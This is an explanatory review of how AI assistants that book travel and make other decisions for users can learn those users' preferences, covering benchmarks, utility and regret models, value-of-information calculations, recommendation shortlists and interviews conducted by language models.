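# Learning what a user wants: efficient and readable preference elicitation for AI assistants that act on a person's behalf

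## What an assistant must learn about its user, and why asking is costly

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by interacting with them. Psychologists and economists developed its formal models between the 1920s and the 1970s. It is now a practical problem for AI assistants, which are systems that take actions for a user, such as booking, buying, scheduling or negotiating. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on text that can hold a conversation and operate other software. Such an assistant can search hundreds of fares in the time a person takes to read one, but it cannot tell which fare suits the user without learning something about them, and the user has little time to teach it.

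Suppose a user types "book me a flight to Lisbon" and goes back to work. The assistant knows the destination but not the dates, the budget, how early the user is willing to leave, or whether they would accept a stop in Madrid or a middle seat. Booking a ticket settles all of these, whether or not the user mentions them. The assistant can ask, or it can infer some preferences from other information, such as a calendar entry for a meeting in Lisbon on Thursday at two. Otherwise it guesses, usually by applying a default that suits an average traveller.

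Requests can be incomplete in different ways. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, illustrates four of them with nearly identical requests for a flight to New York. The user may have forgotten to mention the dates, or may have a preference about layovers but be willing to give it up if necessary. The budget may rule out every available flight, so that the assistant has to negotiate. Or the user may realise that checked luggage matters only after seeing an option that includes it. A direct question would settle the dates, but it wouldn't reveal the luggage preference because the user isn't yet aware of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five language models tested, completed every travel task and scored an average of 0.81 out of 1 for meeting preferences, but it met all of them in only 21% of tasks. Each travel task involved about eleven preferences across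 two to four bookings, so an assistant could get most of them right and still book something wrong. The users were simulated by a language model following a script, and the assistants ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

People also hint at what they want instead of stating it. The simulated travellers in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) never ask for a direct flight, but remark that they keep a packed schedule and like to minimise transit time. When assistants could offer only one option for each part of a trip, the best model of mid-2025 drew out about 26% of the travellers' preferences by asking. Even a good answer helps little if the assistant cannot use it. In one case from *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask better clarifying questions, a traveller wants "the same airline logo on every plane". Before training, the agent copied the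 phrase into a malformed flight search, but afterwards it picked an itinerary that met the wish.

### Advising and acting

When a travel site ranks a bad flight first, the user can scroll past it, because the user still chooses what to buy. An assistant that buys the ticket itself removes that check, so a wrong guess leaves the user with a non-refundable fare. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) describes a hypothetical agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday. It books scenic flights with several layovers and a luxury resort far from the meeting, causing the user to miss meetings.

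Their rule of thumb is that an agent should get permission before steps that use up resources, cannot be undone or might go against the user's preferences, and should perhaps go ahead with the rest. Asking permission for everything also causes problems. In another of their scenarios, an agent that manages social media accounts sends so many updates that the user misses an important one about a post being moved to the same time as a sensitive industry event.

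A query is anything the assistant puts to the user for a response. Each query has an asking cost in time, effort, interruption and sometimes disclosure, as when a question about flexible dates reveals that the trip is for a job interview. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. The agents said that clients often ignore intake forms or leave them incomplete, though some agents send the forms anyway so that clients know what the later conversation will cover. Even willing users may be unable to answer. One traveller had a sense of the hotels she liked but could not turn it into keywords or filters, and preferred to browse until she recognised the right one. The sample is small, though several of the agents had been doing the job for twenty years or more.

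Language models do not reliably strike this balance on their own. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), which mainly argues that users may have no preference about a feature until they learn about it, found that gpt-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. In *AcCoRD*, when a prompt made models state their uncertainty before each step, the weaker ones kept asking questions until they ran out of turns. Llama-3.1-70B's completion rate on travel tasks fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. Human users have no fixed turn limit, but they suffer from elicitation fatigue, which means the care or quality of their answers declines as questions accumulate.

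An assistant can often infer what a user wants from existing records instead of asking. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many researchers share. The agent can ask which one the user means, or it can choose the one who works in the user's field or whom the user has cited before. Travel agents also make inferences about their clients. One told Sun and colleagues that she always asks new clients about a memorable past trip. When a client described a remarkable dinner in Paris, she concluded that food should be a priority in the next plan.

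### Utility, belief and regret

To compare ways of learning about a user, researchers need a measure of how well the assistant did. A preference, in the plainest sense, is a ranking: this user would rather have flight B than flight A. A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the user, so that the better flight gets the higher number. The commonest form is a weighted sum over features. With three features, and with the weights in euros, it might read:

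utility = −price − 60 × (number of stops) − 40 × (1 if the flight leaves before 8:00, otherwise 0)

This comfort-minded traveller would pay €60 to avoid a stop and €40 to avoid a dawn departure. A thrifty traveller might pay only €20 and €10. Three flights to Lisbon compare as follows for these two travellers.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Before 8:00 | Utility if comfort-minded | Utility if thrifty |
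|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €180 | 1 | yes | −280 | −210 |
| B | €240 | 0 | no | −240 | −240 |
| C | €210 | 0 | yes | −250 | −220 |

Only the differences between these numbers matter. Regret is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the option chosen. If the assistant books A for a comfort-minded traveller, regret is 40; if it books B for a thrifty one, regret is 30.

The assistant does not know which kind of traveller it is serving, so it holds a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible weights. The belief before an answer is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. At the first request the assistant is in a cold start, meaning it knows almost nothing about this user, and its prior has to come from elsewhere, typically from what other travellers choose. Suppose the prior is fifty-fifty. The expected regret is then 20 for booking A,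 15 for B, and 10 for C. Flight C is therefore the sensible booking for an assistant that cannot ask, even though neither kind of traveller likes it best.

A weighted sum is a simplification and sometimes a bad one. Sun and colleagues interviewed a traveller who had mentioned a general interest in museums and received an itinerary with four museum visits in three days. The fourth museum adds as much to the sum as the first, even though his interest in them was limited. Choices can also affect one another. A dawn flight may be bearable on its own but unbearable after a late dinner the night before.

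### Kinds of query

In a pairwise comparison, the user chooses between two options, such as flight A at €180 with a stop and flight B at €240 direct. The user can answer quickly, but the assistant learns only about features on which the options differ. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, derive this limit mathematically. In the table, flights B and C are both direct, so the assistant learns nothing about the user's preference on stops from a choice between them.

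A rating question ("How well would C suit you, from 1 to 10?") shows the strength of a preference as well as its direction, but one person's 7 may mean the same as another person's 9. An open question ("What matters to you on this trip?") can bring up something the assistant had no feature for, such as a cello that needs its own seat. It also takes the most effort to answer, because the user has to find the words.

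In a critique, the user reacts to an example. The assistant shows flight A and the user replies, "Like this, but not at dawn." People do this unprompted. In interviews by Sun and colleagues, a mother looking through a filtered list of child-friendly restaurants read a review that called one of them the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to. She immediately ruled it out, although she had not listed noise as a criterion beforehand.

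An assistant can ask the user to choose between gambles, which are options with uncertain outcomes: "Would you take a 45-minute connection that saves €80, if you would miss it one time in ten?" Choices between certain outcomes may not show how much risk a person will accept, and travel involves many risks. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses questions of this type to elicit a scale that ranks gambles by their average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The numerical tests used a simulated decision-maker, so they provide evidence about the method's accuracy but not about how people react to such questions.

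### Noisy answers

People misread, hurry and change their minds, and sometimes two flights really are about equally good. The standard model therefore treats a choice as likely, never certain, to follow utility:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)) / T))

Here u(a) − u(b) is how much better option a is for the user, and exp is the exponential function. T, the temperature, measures how noisy the answers are, in the same units as utility. The user nearly always picks the better option when T is small compared with the difference in utility, and picks almost at random when T is large. For the comfort-minded traveller, flight B's utility is 40 higher than flight A's, so the formula gives an 88% chance that this traveller says B when T is 20 and a 60% chance when T is 100. If two flights are equally good, the chance is 50% at any temperature.

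Notation varies between papers. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) also uses a temperature but multiplies the difference by it, so its temperature is 1/T in our notation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls the multiplier an inverse temperature, and the Stanford slides omit T, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same Stanford course, places it in a line of work from Thurstone's psychophysics in 1927 through McFadden's econometrics in 1974 to current methods for training language models on human judgements.

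The formula also turns an answer into a posterior. With T still at 20, a comfort-minded traveller answers B 88% of the time and a thrifty one 18% of the time. If the user answers B, the probability that they are comfort-minded rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.18), or about 83%. The expected regret of booking B falls from 15 to about 5, while that of C stays at 10, so after one easy question the assistant should switch from C to B.

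Some methods assume that users never answer by mistake. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) makes this assumption and discards every set of weights that contradicts an answer. This is fast, but if a thrifty traveller chose "B" by mistake even once, the method would permanently rule out the weights that describe them.

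The noisy model also has gaps. Its formula implies that people answer more reliably as the difference in utility between two options grows. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) questions this, suggesting that when options differ too much, people may have no common basis for comparing them and answer unreliably again. For example, a user may struggle to compare a red-eye with two stops to a business-class seat at five times the price. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) adds that a person may hold several conflicting utilities. Someone torn between saving money and arriving rested is not making random errors in reporting a single utility, so a higher T misdescribes them.

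### Few questions, and a model the user can read

Users need an elicitation method to be efficient, with few queries and easy ones. They also need it to be readable, so that they can inspect and correct the preference model (the assistant's stored representation of what the user wants, with its uncertainty). Bansal and colleagues recommend making inferred preferences visible, and point to ChatGPT's list of remembered facts, which the user can delete one by one. Sun and colleagues likewise want constraints and preferences to stay visible and editable throughout planning.

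The two demands can conflict. An assistant might keep probabilities over the weights of forty features, together with all the correlations between them. It would then learn more from each answer, since a traveller's choice of a direct flight would also shift the estimate for departure times. But no traveller will check forty weights and 780 correlations. A note that reads "avoids flights before 8:00" takes a second to check, but it doesn't record how strongly the traveller dislikes early flights. The comfort-minded traveller would gladly get up early to save €100, and an assistant that follows the note will never offer that fare. Reading a long page of rules also takes the user's time, just as answering questions does. However, readable notes can also make learning more efficient, because a user who glances at a wrong note can correct an error that would take several comparisons to uncover.

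Researchers hold five broad views on how an assistant should learn what a user wants. Some would build an explicit utility model and use it to compute the best question to ask. Others would let a language model conduct the interview. A third group would skip most questions and infer preferences from behaviour. A fourth thinks people form many of their preferences while making the decision, and wants the assistant to help them do so. A fifth favours a structured model, built up in conversation, that the user can read and correct. Much of the disagreement is about when the expected gain in the user's utility justifies the burden of a question, how fast people tire, whether readable models are accurate and assistants follow them, and how well an agent can represent somebody after a short interview.

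## The case for an explicit utility model and computed questions

An assistant can choose a question in the same way that it chooses a flight. It keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions, estimates how much the answer to each question would improve the booking, and asks the question with the largest estimated improvement. When no question would improve the booking by much, it stops asking and books the flight. Every question then has a reason based on the user's interests, and the assumptions behind it are explicit enough for someone to check.

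The utility functions come from multiattribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The theory describes an outcome as a list of attribute values, such as a price, a number of stops and a departure time, and a utility function gives each list a number. Ten attributes with three values each produce 59,049 lists, far more than anyone could ask about. But if each attribute adds to utility independently of the others, the function needs only thirty numbers, one for each value of each attribute. The weighted sum for the Lisbon flights is a simple case. A more flexible form, generalised additive utility, lets attributes that affect one another share a function, so that a dawn flight after a late dinner gets its own number.

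Analysts traditionally measured a person's utilities with a procedure called the standard gamble. They give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then they offer the person a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. They vary p until the person finds the two equally attractive. If that happens at 0.7, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. Every outcome needs its own series of questions, and people make most of their errors near the point of indifference, where each series ends. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, add that people need training before they can answer such questions, and that many still contradict themselves afterwards. Clinicians often avoided the interviews by using one utility function for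 all patients. In prenatal care, this led to a recommendation of testing for all women over 35.

### Asking only what the decision needs

Chajewska and colleagues treated a person's utility function as uncertain rather than trying to find it exactly. They estimated its probability distribution from people who had already completed full interviews. Their example was prenatal testing, where a woman decides whether to have one of two tests, both of which carry some risk of miscarriage, and then whether to continue the pregnancy. The model had 108 possible outcomes.

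Their program first finds the plan with the highest expected utility under the current distribution. It then estimates the expected loss from recommending that plan by drawing many utility functions from the distribution and averaging how far the plan falls short of the best plan for each. If the loss is below a threshold, the program recommends the plan. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value, updates the distribution and starts again.

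Each question is a single gamble with a fixed p, and the next one may concern a different outcome. p could be anything between 0 and 1, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question always uses a value at which two plans tie. In the Lisbon example, flights A and C both leave at dawn, and A costs €180 with a stop while C costs €210 without one. They tie for a traveller who would pay at most €30 to avoid a stop. The assistant can therefore choose between them by asking, "Would you pay €30 extra to avoid a stop?" If it asks about €80 and the user says no, it still doesn't know which to book.

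The test data were 51 utility functions that researchers had elicited from pregnant women for an earlier study. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest, repeating this with each fifth held out in turn. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations fell short of the best by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to 0.015 or less. But one woman's utility function took 16 questions, and the worst recommendation under the looser threshold fell 0.28 short of the best.

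The questions were also fairly easy. The first was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, although the third was only 0.13 away. All the answers came from the recorded utility functions, so the experiment shows how few questions the method needs when nobody misunderstands them.

### Calculating the value of a question

In an example with only two flights, A is cheap with a stop and B is direct, and the user is either price-minded or time-minded. Utilities here run from 0 to 1, unlike the earlier ones in euros. A price-minded user gets a utility of 1.0 from A and 0.5 from B, while a time-minded user gets 0.2 from A and 0.9 from B. Based on similar travellers, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user being price-minded.

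| Flight | Price-minded (0.6) | Time-minded (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

Without asking, the assistant books A and expects a utility of 0.68. Suppose it instead asks whether price or time matters more on this trip, and the user answers truthfully. The assistant books A for a utility of 1.0 if the answer is "price", which has probability 0.6, and B for 0.9 if the answer is "time", which has probability 0.4. Before hearing the answer, it expects a utility of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the question is worth 0.96 − 0.68 = 0.28.

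The same steps give the value of any question, which the literature calls its expected value of information:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now)

For each possible answer, the assistant updates its beliefs, finds the option that is now best, and weights that option's expected utility by the answer's probability. It then sums these weighted utilities. The question's value can't be negative if the model of the user is right, because the assistant can ignore the answer. The assistant must still subtract the utility lost by asking before deciding whether to ask.

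Suppose next that users give the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant hears "price" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A price-minded user is then 93% likely, so it books A. It hears "time" with probability 0.42, in which case a time-minded user is 86% likely and it books B. There are now four cases to add up:

- price-minded, answers "price", gets A: 0.54 × 1.0 = 0.540
- time-minded, answers "price", gets A: 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008
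- price-minded, answers "time", gets B: 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.030
- time-minded, answers "time", gets B: 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324

The total is 0.902, so the question is worth 0.222. It is still worth asking a fairly careless user, since its value reaches zero only when about 48% of answers are wrong.

The assistant's existing belief matters more. If it is 90% sure that the user is price-minded, a truthful answer is worth only 0.07, and an answer with a 10% error rate is worth 0.018. If it is 95% sure, an answer with that error rate is worth nothing. Even after hearing "time", the assistant would think it more likely that the user had answered by mistake than that the user was time-minded, and A would still be the better booking.

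This calculation is what researchers call myopic, because it looks only one question ahead. It can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a night train has a utility of 1.0 for a user who sleeps well on trains and has the evening free, and 0 for anyone else. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding, and a flight has a utility of 0.6 either way. After one "yes", the train's expected utility is still only 0.5, so the assistant books the flight whatever the answer, and each question on its own has a value of zero. Asking both raises expected utility from 0.6 to 0.7. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats elicitation as planning the whole sequence of questions while the user's utility stays hidden. The number of possible sequences grows so quickly that exact planning is practical only for small problems, so most methods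 look only one question ahead.

### Information that changes no decision

A common alternative is to ask whatever would reduce the assistant's uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A question's information gain is the expected fall in entropy. Stanford's course slides express it as a difference between two quantities:

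information gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the utilities were known)

The first part is large when the assistant cannot predict what the user will say, and the second is small when the user would answer clearly. A question therefore scores well when the assistant is unsure of the answer but the user is not. Comparing a flight with itself scores zero, because even someone who knew the user perfectly could only guess the answer.

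In the flight example, a truthful answer about price and time yields 0.97 bits. Suppose the assistant also considers it equally likely that the user prefers to fly home in the morning or in the evening. A truthful answer about that preference yields a full bit, but if only one flight home fits the user's calendar, the answer cannot change the booking, so the question has no value. An assistant that maximises information gain would still ask about the flight home first. When 10% of answers are wrong, the question about price and time loses nearly half of its information gain, which drops to 0.51 bits, but only about a fifth of its value.

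Boutilier describes the same problem in general terms. The utilities of outcomes that are impossible in a given situation don't affect the decision, and even relevant information may barely improve it. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) likewise object to information gain because often only a small part of what a system could learn about a user affects its recommendation, though they concede that information gain is often easier to compute.

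Information gain is easier to justify when nobody knows which decisions lie ahead. A preference for evening flights is useless for this trip but may settle the next one, and a calculation that covers only the current booking assigns it no value. Robotics researchers usually don't know which decisions their robots will face. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, published by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues in 2017, helped bring chosen comparisons into the field. A reward function is a robot's version of a utility function and scores a whole trajectory, such as a car's path through traffic. In the version that Stanford's slides describe, the score is a weighted sum of known features. A person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, which rules out every set of weights that would have favoured the other. The program chooses the pair that will rule out the most sets whichever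 way the person answers. In a driving simulator, the car drove erratically before any comparisons, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. Seventy answers may be reasonable for a reward function that a robot will use in thousands of situations, but few travellers would answer that many questions to book a flight.

### Deciding without a prior

The value of a question depends on the prior, and a new service may have no earlier users from whom to estimate one. Minimax regret does not require a prior. The assistant keeps a set of utility functions that the user might have, without assigning them probabilities. For each option, it finds the largest regret under any function in the set, and it chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

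In the two-flight example, booking A causes a regret of 0.7 if the user is time-minded, and booking B causes a regret of 0.5 if the user is price-minded. Minimax regret therefore selects B, whereas expected utility selected A. Booking B limits the regret to at most 0.5, but the assistant would still book it if 95% of similar travellers were price-minded, and most of them would be worse off than with A.

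The same criterion can choose questions. Suppose the assistant has to choose between A and C, and knows only that avoiding a stop is worth between €0 and €100 to the user. Booking A could lead to regret of up to €70, and booking C up to €30, so without asking it books C. If it first asks whether the user would pay €50 to avoid a stop, it can book C with no regret after a "yes", but after a "no" the best it can do is book A, with a possible regret of €20. Asking about €30 leaves no regret after either answer. The assistant judges each question by the largest regret that could remain after any answer, so it asks about €30.

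*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) compares several ways of choosing standard gambles to reduce regret in as few questions as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) deals with products that a system must assemble from parts under fixed rules, much as a trip combines flights, trains and a hotel that must fit together. The same paper is the source of a popular shortcut for choosing the next question. The assistant asks the user to compare its current choice, say flight A, with the option that would make that choice look worst, say flight B.

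Minimax regret, like other methods that assume error-free answers, can permanently rule out the user's true utility function after a single mistaken answer. With the probabilistic approach, a mistake only lowers that function's probability, and later answers can raise it again.

### The best shortlist is also the best question

An assistant choosing which flights to show a user can have two goals: to include the flights the user is most likely to want, and to learn as much as possible from how the user compares them. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that under fairly general conditions, both goals lead to the same list.

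A shortlist is worth the utility the user can expect after picking from it. If the assistant shows A and B, a price-minded user picks A for 1.0 and a time-minded user picks B for 0.9. The list is therefore worth 0.96, the same as the truthful answer to the question about price and time. The individually best flights do not always make the best list. Suppose there is a third flight, A2, that is identical to A but slightly more expensive, with utilities of 0.99 for the price-minded user and 0.19 for the time-minded user. Its expected utility is 0.67, which ranks it above B. A site that displays the top two flights would show A and A2, a list worth only 0.68.

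The proof starts with any list of flights used as a question and replaces each flight with the one the assistant would recommend if the user picked that flight. For example, if picking A would reveal that another flight, D, suits the user even better, D replaces A. When users choose without error, the new list is worth at least as much as a recommendation as the old list was as a question, so no question of this kind can beat the best list of recommendations. It also follows that when the user picks a flight from the best list, the assistant can book it, because it cannot find a better one in the catalogue given what it then knows.

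Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, combine this result with a matching one for minimax regret, on which they first published in 2009. The result still holds if users sometimes make mistakes, provided they pick each of the wrong options with the same small probability. Under the model in which errors are more likely between options of similar value, the best list of recommendations is only nearly the best question, but the paper bounds the difference. Mistakes also make longer lists less attractive, because each poor option is another one the user might pick by accident.

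The result suggests that an assistant acting on its own can sensibly interrupt the user by offering two well-chosen flights. The user makes one decision, which can complete the booking and also improve the model for next time. The result covers only choices from a list, so it does not show that a shortlist is better than an open question or a question about a single attribute.

### Large catalogues

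Finding the most valuable question takes a lot of computing. To evaluate one comparison, the assistant must search the whole catalogue for the best option after each possible answer, and it must repeat this for every other comparison. A thousand options give 499,500 pairs, and a million give about 500 billion. One day's flights to Lisbon are few enough to search this way, but whole trips are not, since 50 outward flights, 50 return flights and 200 hotels already make 500,000 combinations. An exhaustive search over pairs from a catalogue of 1,682 films took Vendrov and colleagues more than a day.

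Their own method starts by allowing options that don't exist, such as a flight with 0.4 stops. Once attributes can vary continuously, the value of a comparison changes smoothly with them. The program can then calculate which small change to each attribute would raise that value fastest, make the change and repeat, as in neural network training. At the end, it replaces the imaginary options with real ones by finding, for each possible answer, the real option that would best suit a user who gave that answer. This is the substitution from Viappiani and Boutilier's proof. The program doesn't simply take the nearest real options, because two flights close to the imaginary pair might differ only in ways that don't help reveal what the user wants.

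On artificial data with 5,000 items, the best version of the method needed five comparisons to cut average regret from 10.45 to 1.0, and the main rival methods needed seven. Results on real catalogues were more mixed. For films, the method needed six comparisons to cut regret to about a tenth of its starting level, no fewer than exhaustive search or two older approximations. A crude rule, which draws a few possible users at random from the assistant's beliefs and compares their favourite films, needed only five. Exhaustive search led after the first two questions but then lost its advantage, probably because it looks only one question ahead. With 200,000 books from Goodreads, the method lagged behind until Vendrov and colleagues used the crude rule to supply its starting point.

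Its clearest advantage was speed, and someone waiting for the next question would notice the difference. With a million books and five shown in each question, a standard approximation took 17.6 seconds per question, while the two fastest gradient versions took 3.1 seconds and 1.0 second.

Vendrov and colleagues also used the method to find partial comparisons, which mention only one or a few attributes and ask the user to assume everything else is equal. For example, "Direct or with one stop, other things being equal?" is easier to answer than a choice between two complete itineraries. With one attribute and short lists, the method's questions were nearly as good as the best possible one, but a simple step-by-step search did better with several attributes and longer lists.

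Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, removed the utility function from the calculation. The formula for a question's value needs only the probability of each answer and the expected utility after the assistant hears it. Martin and colleagues trained neural networks to predict both from the questions and answers in past sessions and how well each final recommendation served the user. The assistant puts these predictions into the formula, so it has no distribution over weights to update. It can also look several questions ahead by exploring the most promising sequences first.

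They tested this on two datasets of film ratings and one of Amazon music reviews, asking simulated users up to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked a given genre. Each user had a 10% chance of quitting at each step. The model-free versions did at least as well as versions with an explicit distribution, and usually ran faster, because a prediction takes a single pass through a network. Searching every possible sequence of questions gave better recommendations than searching selected sequences, but was feasible only on the dataset with 18 genres.

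Martin and colleagues keep the most persuasive part of this view, since they judge a question by how much it improves the outcome, but they lose the part that a user could inspect. Their network maps past answers to predicted satisfaction and has no entry for how much this traveller dislikes stops. The method also needs a large record of earlier sessions that includes some measure of user satisfaction. They generated theirs by asking simulated users random questions, which covers the possible questions far more evenly than a working service's records would.

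### Wrong answers and missing features

All the calculations in this approach depend on a model of how people answer. If users are wrong 30% of the time and the assistant assumes 10%, it will expect the question about price and time to add 0.222 when it actually adds 0.106. The question still helps, but the assistant will ask too many questions and trust the answers too much.

Repeated errors do more harm than isolated ones because the standard model treats each error as independent. Suppose a price-minded user takes "time" to mean punctuality and answers "time" to three versions of the question. An assistant that assumes independent answers with a 10% error rate will put the chance that this user is price-minded at about 0.2%, and so will have no reason to ask again. People do make systematic errors. Chajewska and colleagues cite research in which the order of the probabilities in a series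 of standard gambles affected the resulting utilities, which independent errors would not cause.

The experiments barely test this risk. The simulated users in Vendrov and colleagues' study answered according to the same kind of formula that the assistant used to interpret them, and Martin and colleagues' users had tidy numerical preferences too. Such experiments can establish that one method finds good questions faster than another, but not how many questions a real traveller needs, which is probably more than the simulated users needed.

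Someone must also choose the features. Viappiani and Boutilier state that their framework takes the structure of the utility function as given. This is reasonable for prices and stops, because airlines publish them. But people also want a "relaxed" connection or a "decent" airline, and no database records those. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, call such descriptions soft attributes and learn their meaning from the tags that users attach to items. A recommender system already represents each film as a point in a many-dimensional space, based on people's ratings. Biyik and colleagues use the films that people have tagged "funny" to estimate which direction in that space corresponds to being funnier. The system can then show a few films and ask whether the user would like something funnier or less funny.

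Biyik and colleagues interpret the reply by assuming that the user imagines an ideal film and compares it with the average of those on the screen. They also model uncertainty about what a tag means, to account for thin or inconsistent tagging when interpreting answers. They ignore the possibility that two users mean different things by "funny". That possibility would be harder to ignore in a travel assistant, since a relaxed connection might be 90 minutes for one person and four hours for another.

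Soft attributes widen the list of features, but somebody still has to add each one. If the model has no feature for large instruments, no computed question will cover the traveller's cello. The assistant may still become nearly certain about its choice of flight, and stop asking questions because the expected loss has fallen below the threshold. "Is there anything else I should know?" would reveal the cello, but the formula gives that question no value because the model can't represent an answer involving a cello. Developers can have a language model propose features for each new user, but this helps only if it proposes the right ones or the user gets a chance to bring them up.

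## The case for letting a language model conduct the interview

A language model can ask about needs that its developers never thought of. Writing about travel includes stories of musicians arguing with gate agents, parents planning flights around naps and diabetics working out how to carry insulin, and a model trained on that writing can bring up any of these subjects. When a user wants a flight to Lisbon, it might ask, "Are you bringing anything bulky or fragile?" If the user replies, "My cello, and I'm never putting it in the hold again," the model can infer that the user needs a second seat, that a small propeller plane may have no room for the cello, and that a much higher fare is probably acceptable.

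This breadth is the main reason for letting a language model conduct the interview. The same program can move from flights to restaurants to a dentist's appointment without a new list of attributes. Users can answer in their own words and mention things that no question covered. But the assistant no longer has an explicit distribution over utility functions, so it can't calculate how useful a question would be. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether its questions help.

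### How GATE works

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They developed it because the usual ways of telling a model what one wants leave too much work to the user. People who write a description can include anything, but they have to think of everything in advance. People who label examples, by marking articles "like" or "dislike" for instance, can get help from a program that picks informative examples, but they can't explain their labels. In GATE the model asks and the user answers freely:

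1. A developer writes a short description of what the model should find out, such as which articles a person likes to read.
2. The program gives the model this description and the conversation so far, and requests the most informative next question, in plain and "bite-sized" form.
3. The user answers, the program adds the answer to the transcript, and the model asks again until time runs out.
4. For each new case, the program gives the model the transcript and requests the probability that this user would say yes.

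"Most informative" is only a phrase in the prompt, and no step calculates information gain. The preference model is simply the transcript.

Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. The model could invent an example for the user to judge, which for a traveller might be "Would you take a direct flight at 6:40 for €210?" It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you mind flying before 8:00?" Or it could ask an open question, such as "What went wrong on your last trip?" They also tried a conversation with no fixed form of question, but the model repeated itself, became incoherent, or strayed from the task to follow the user's latest remark.

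They describe the goal as maximising

α × (agreement between the model's judgements and the user's) − β × (cost to the user)

where α and β say how much each part matters. This is the familiar trade-off between the value of a question and its asking cost. GATE doesn't optimise the expression, however. The experiments gave every method the same amount of time and compared how well the model's judgements then agreed with the user's.

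### Five-minute interviews with 388 people

The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Li and colleagues published their planned analyses beforehand. They covered three tasks.

| Task | What the model had to predict | Test cases | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article recommendation | Would this person like to read the article? | 16 | 183 |
| Moral judgement | Would this person find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in the situation described? | 28 | 121 |
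| Email addresses | Would this person consider the address well formed? | 54 | 84 |

Each participant used one method for up to five minutes and then judged the test cases. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. In every task, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of talking to the model. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news articles. One group saw a random selection, while the other saw articles from 15 clusters in rotation, to make the examples more varied. Each combination of task and method had 19 to 31 participants.

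The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted "yes" with probability 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. After each minute, Li and colleagues measured how much the score had improved over GPT-4's guesses without any information, so a method did better if it improved the predictions sooner or by more.

All three kinds of GATE question improved on uninformed guesses in all three tasks, although in the email task only the improvement from generated examples was statistically significant. Open questions beat every alternative to GATE on articles and emails, and did about as well as written paragraphs on moral judgements. The email result is less impressive because the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk"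 but later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

Li and colleagues were more cautious when they first reported these experiments in 2023. They found that GATE beat written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons when speed counted and in six when it didn't. The 2023 version also singled out yes-or-no questions, which had beaten written paragraphs in every task, but the groups were too small to show which kind of question is best.

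Much of GATE's advantage was speed. By five minutes, fewer of the differences between methods were statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the interviews produced good results early and then levelled off, so further questions may not have been worthwhile. That suits a busy traveller, who is more likely to give an assistant one minute than five.

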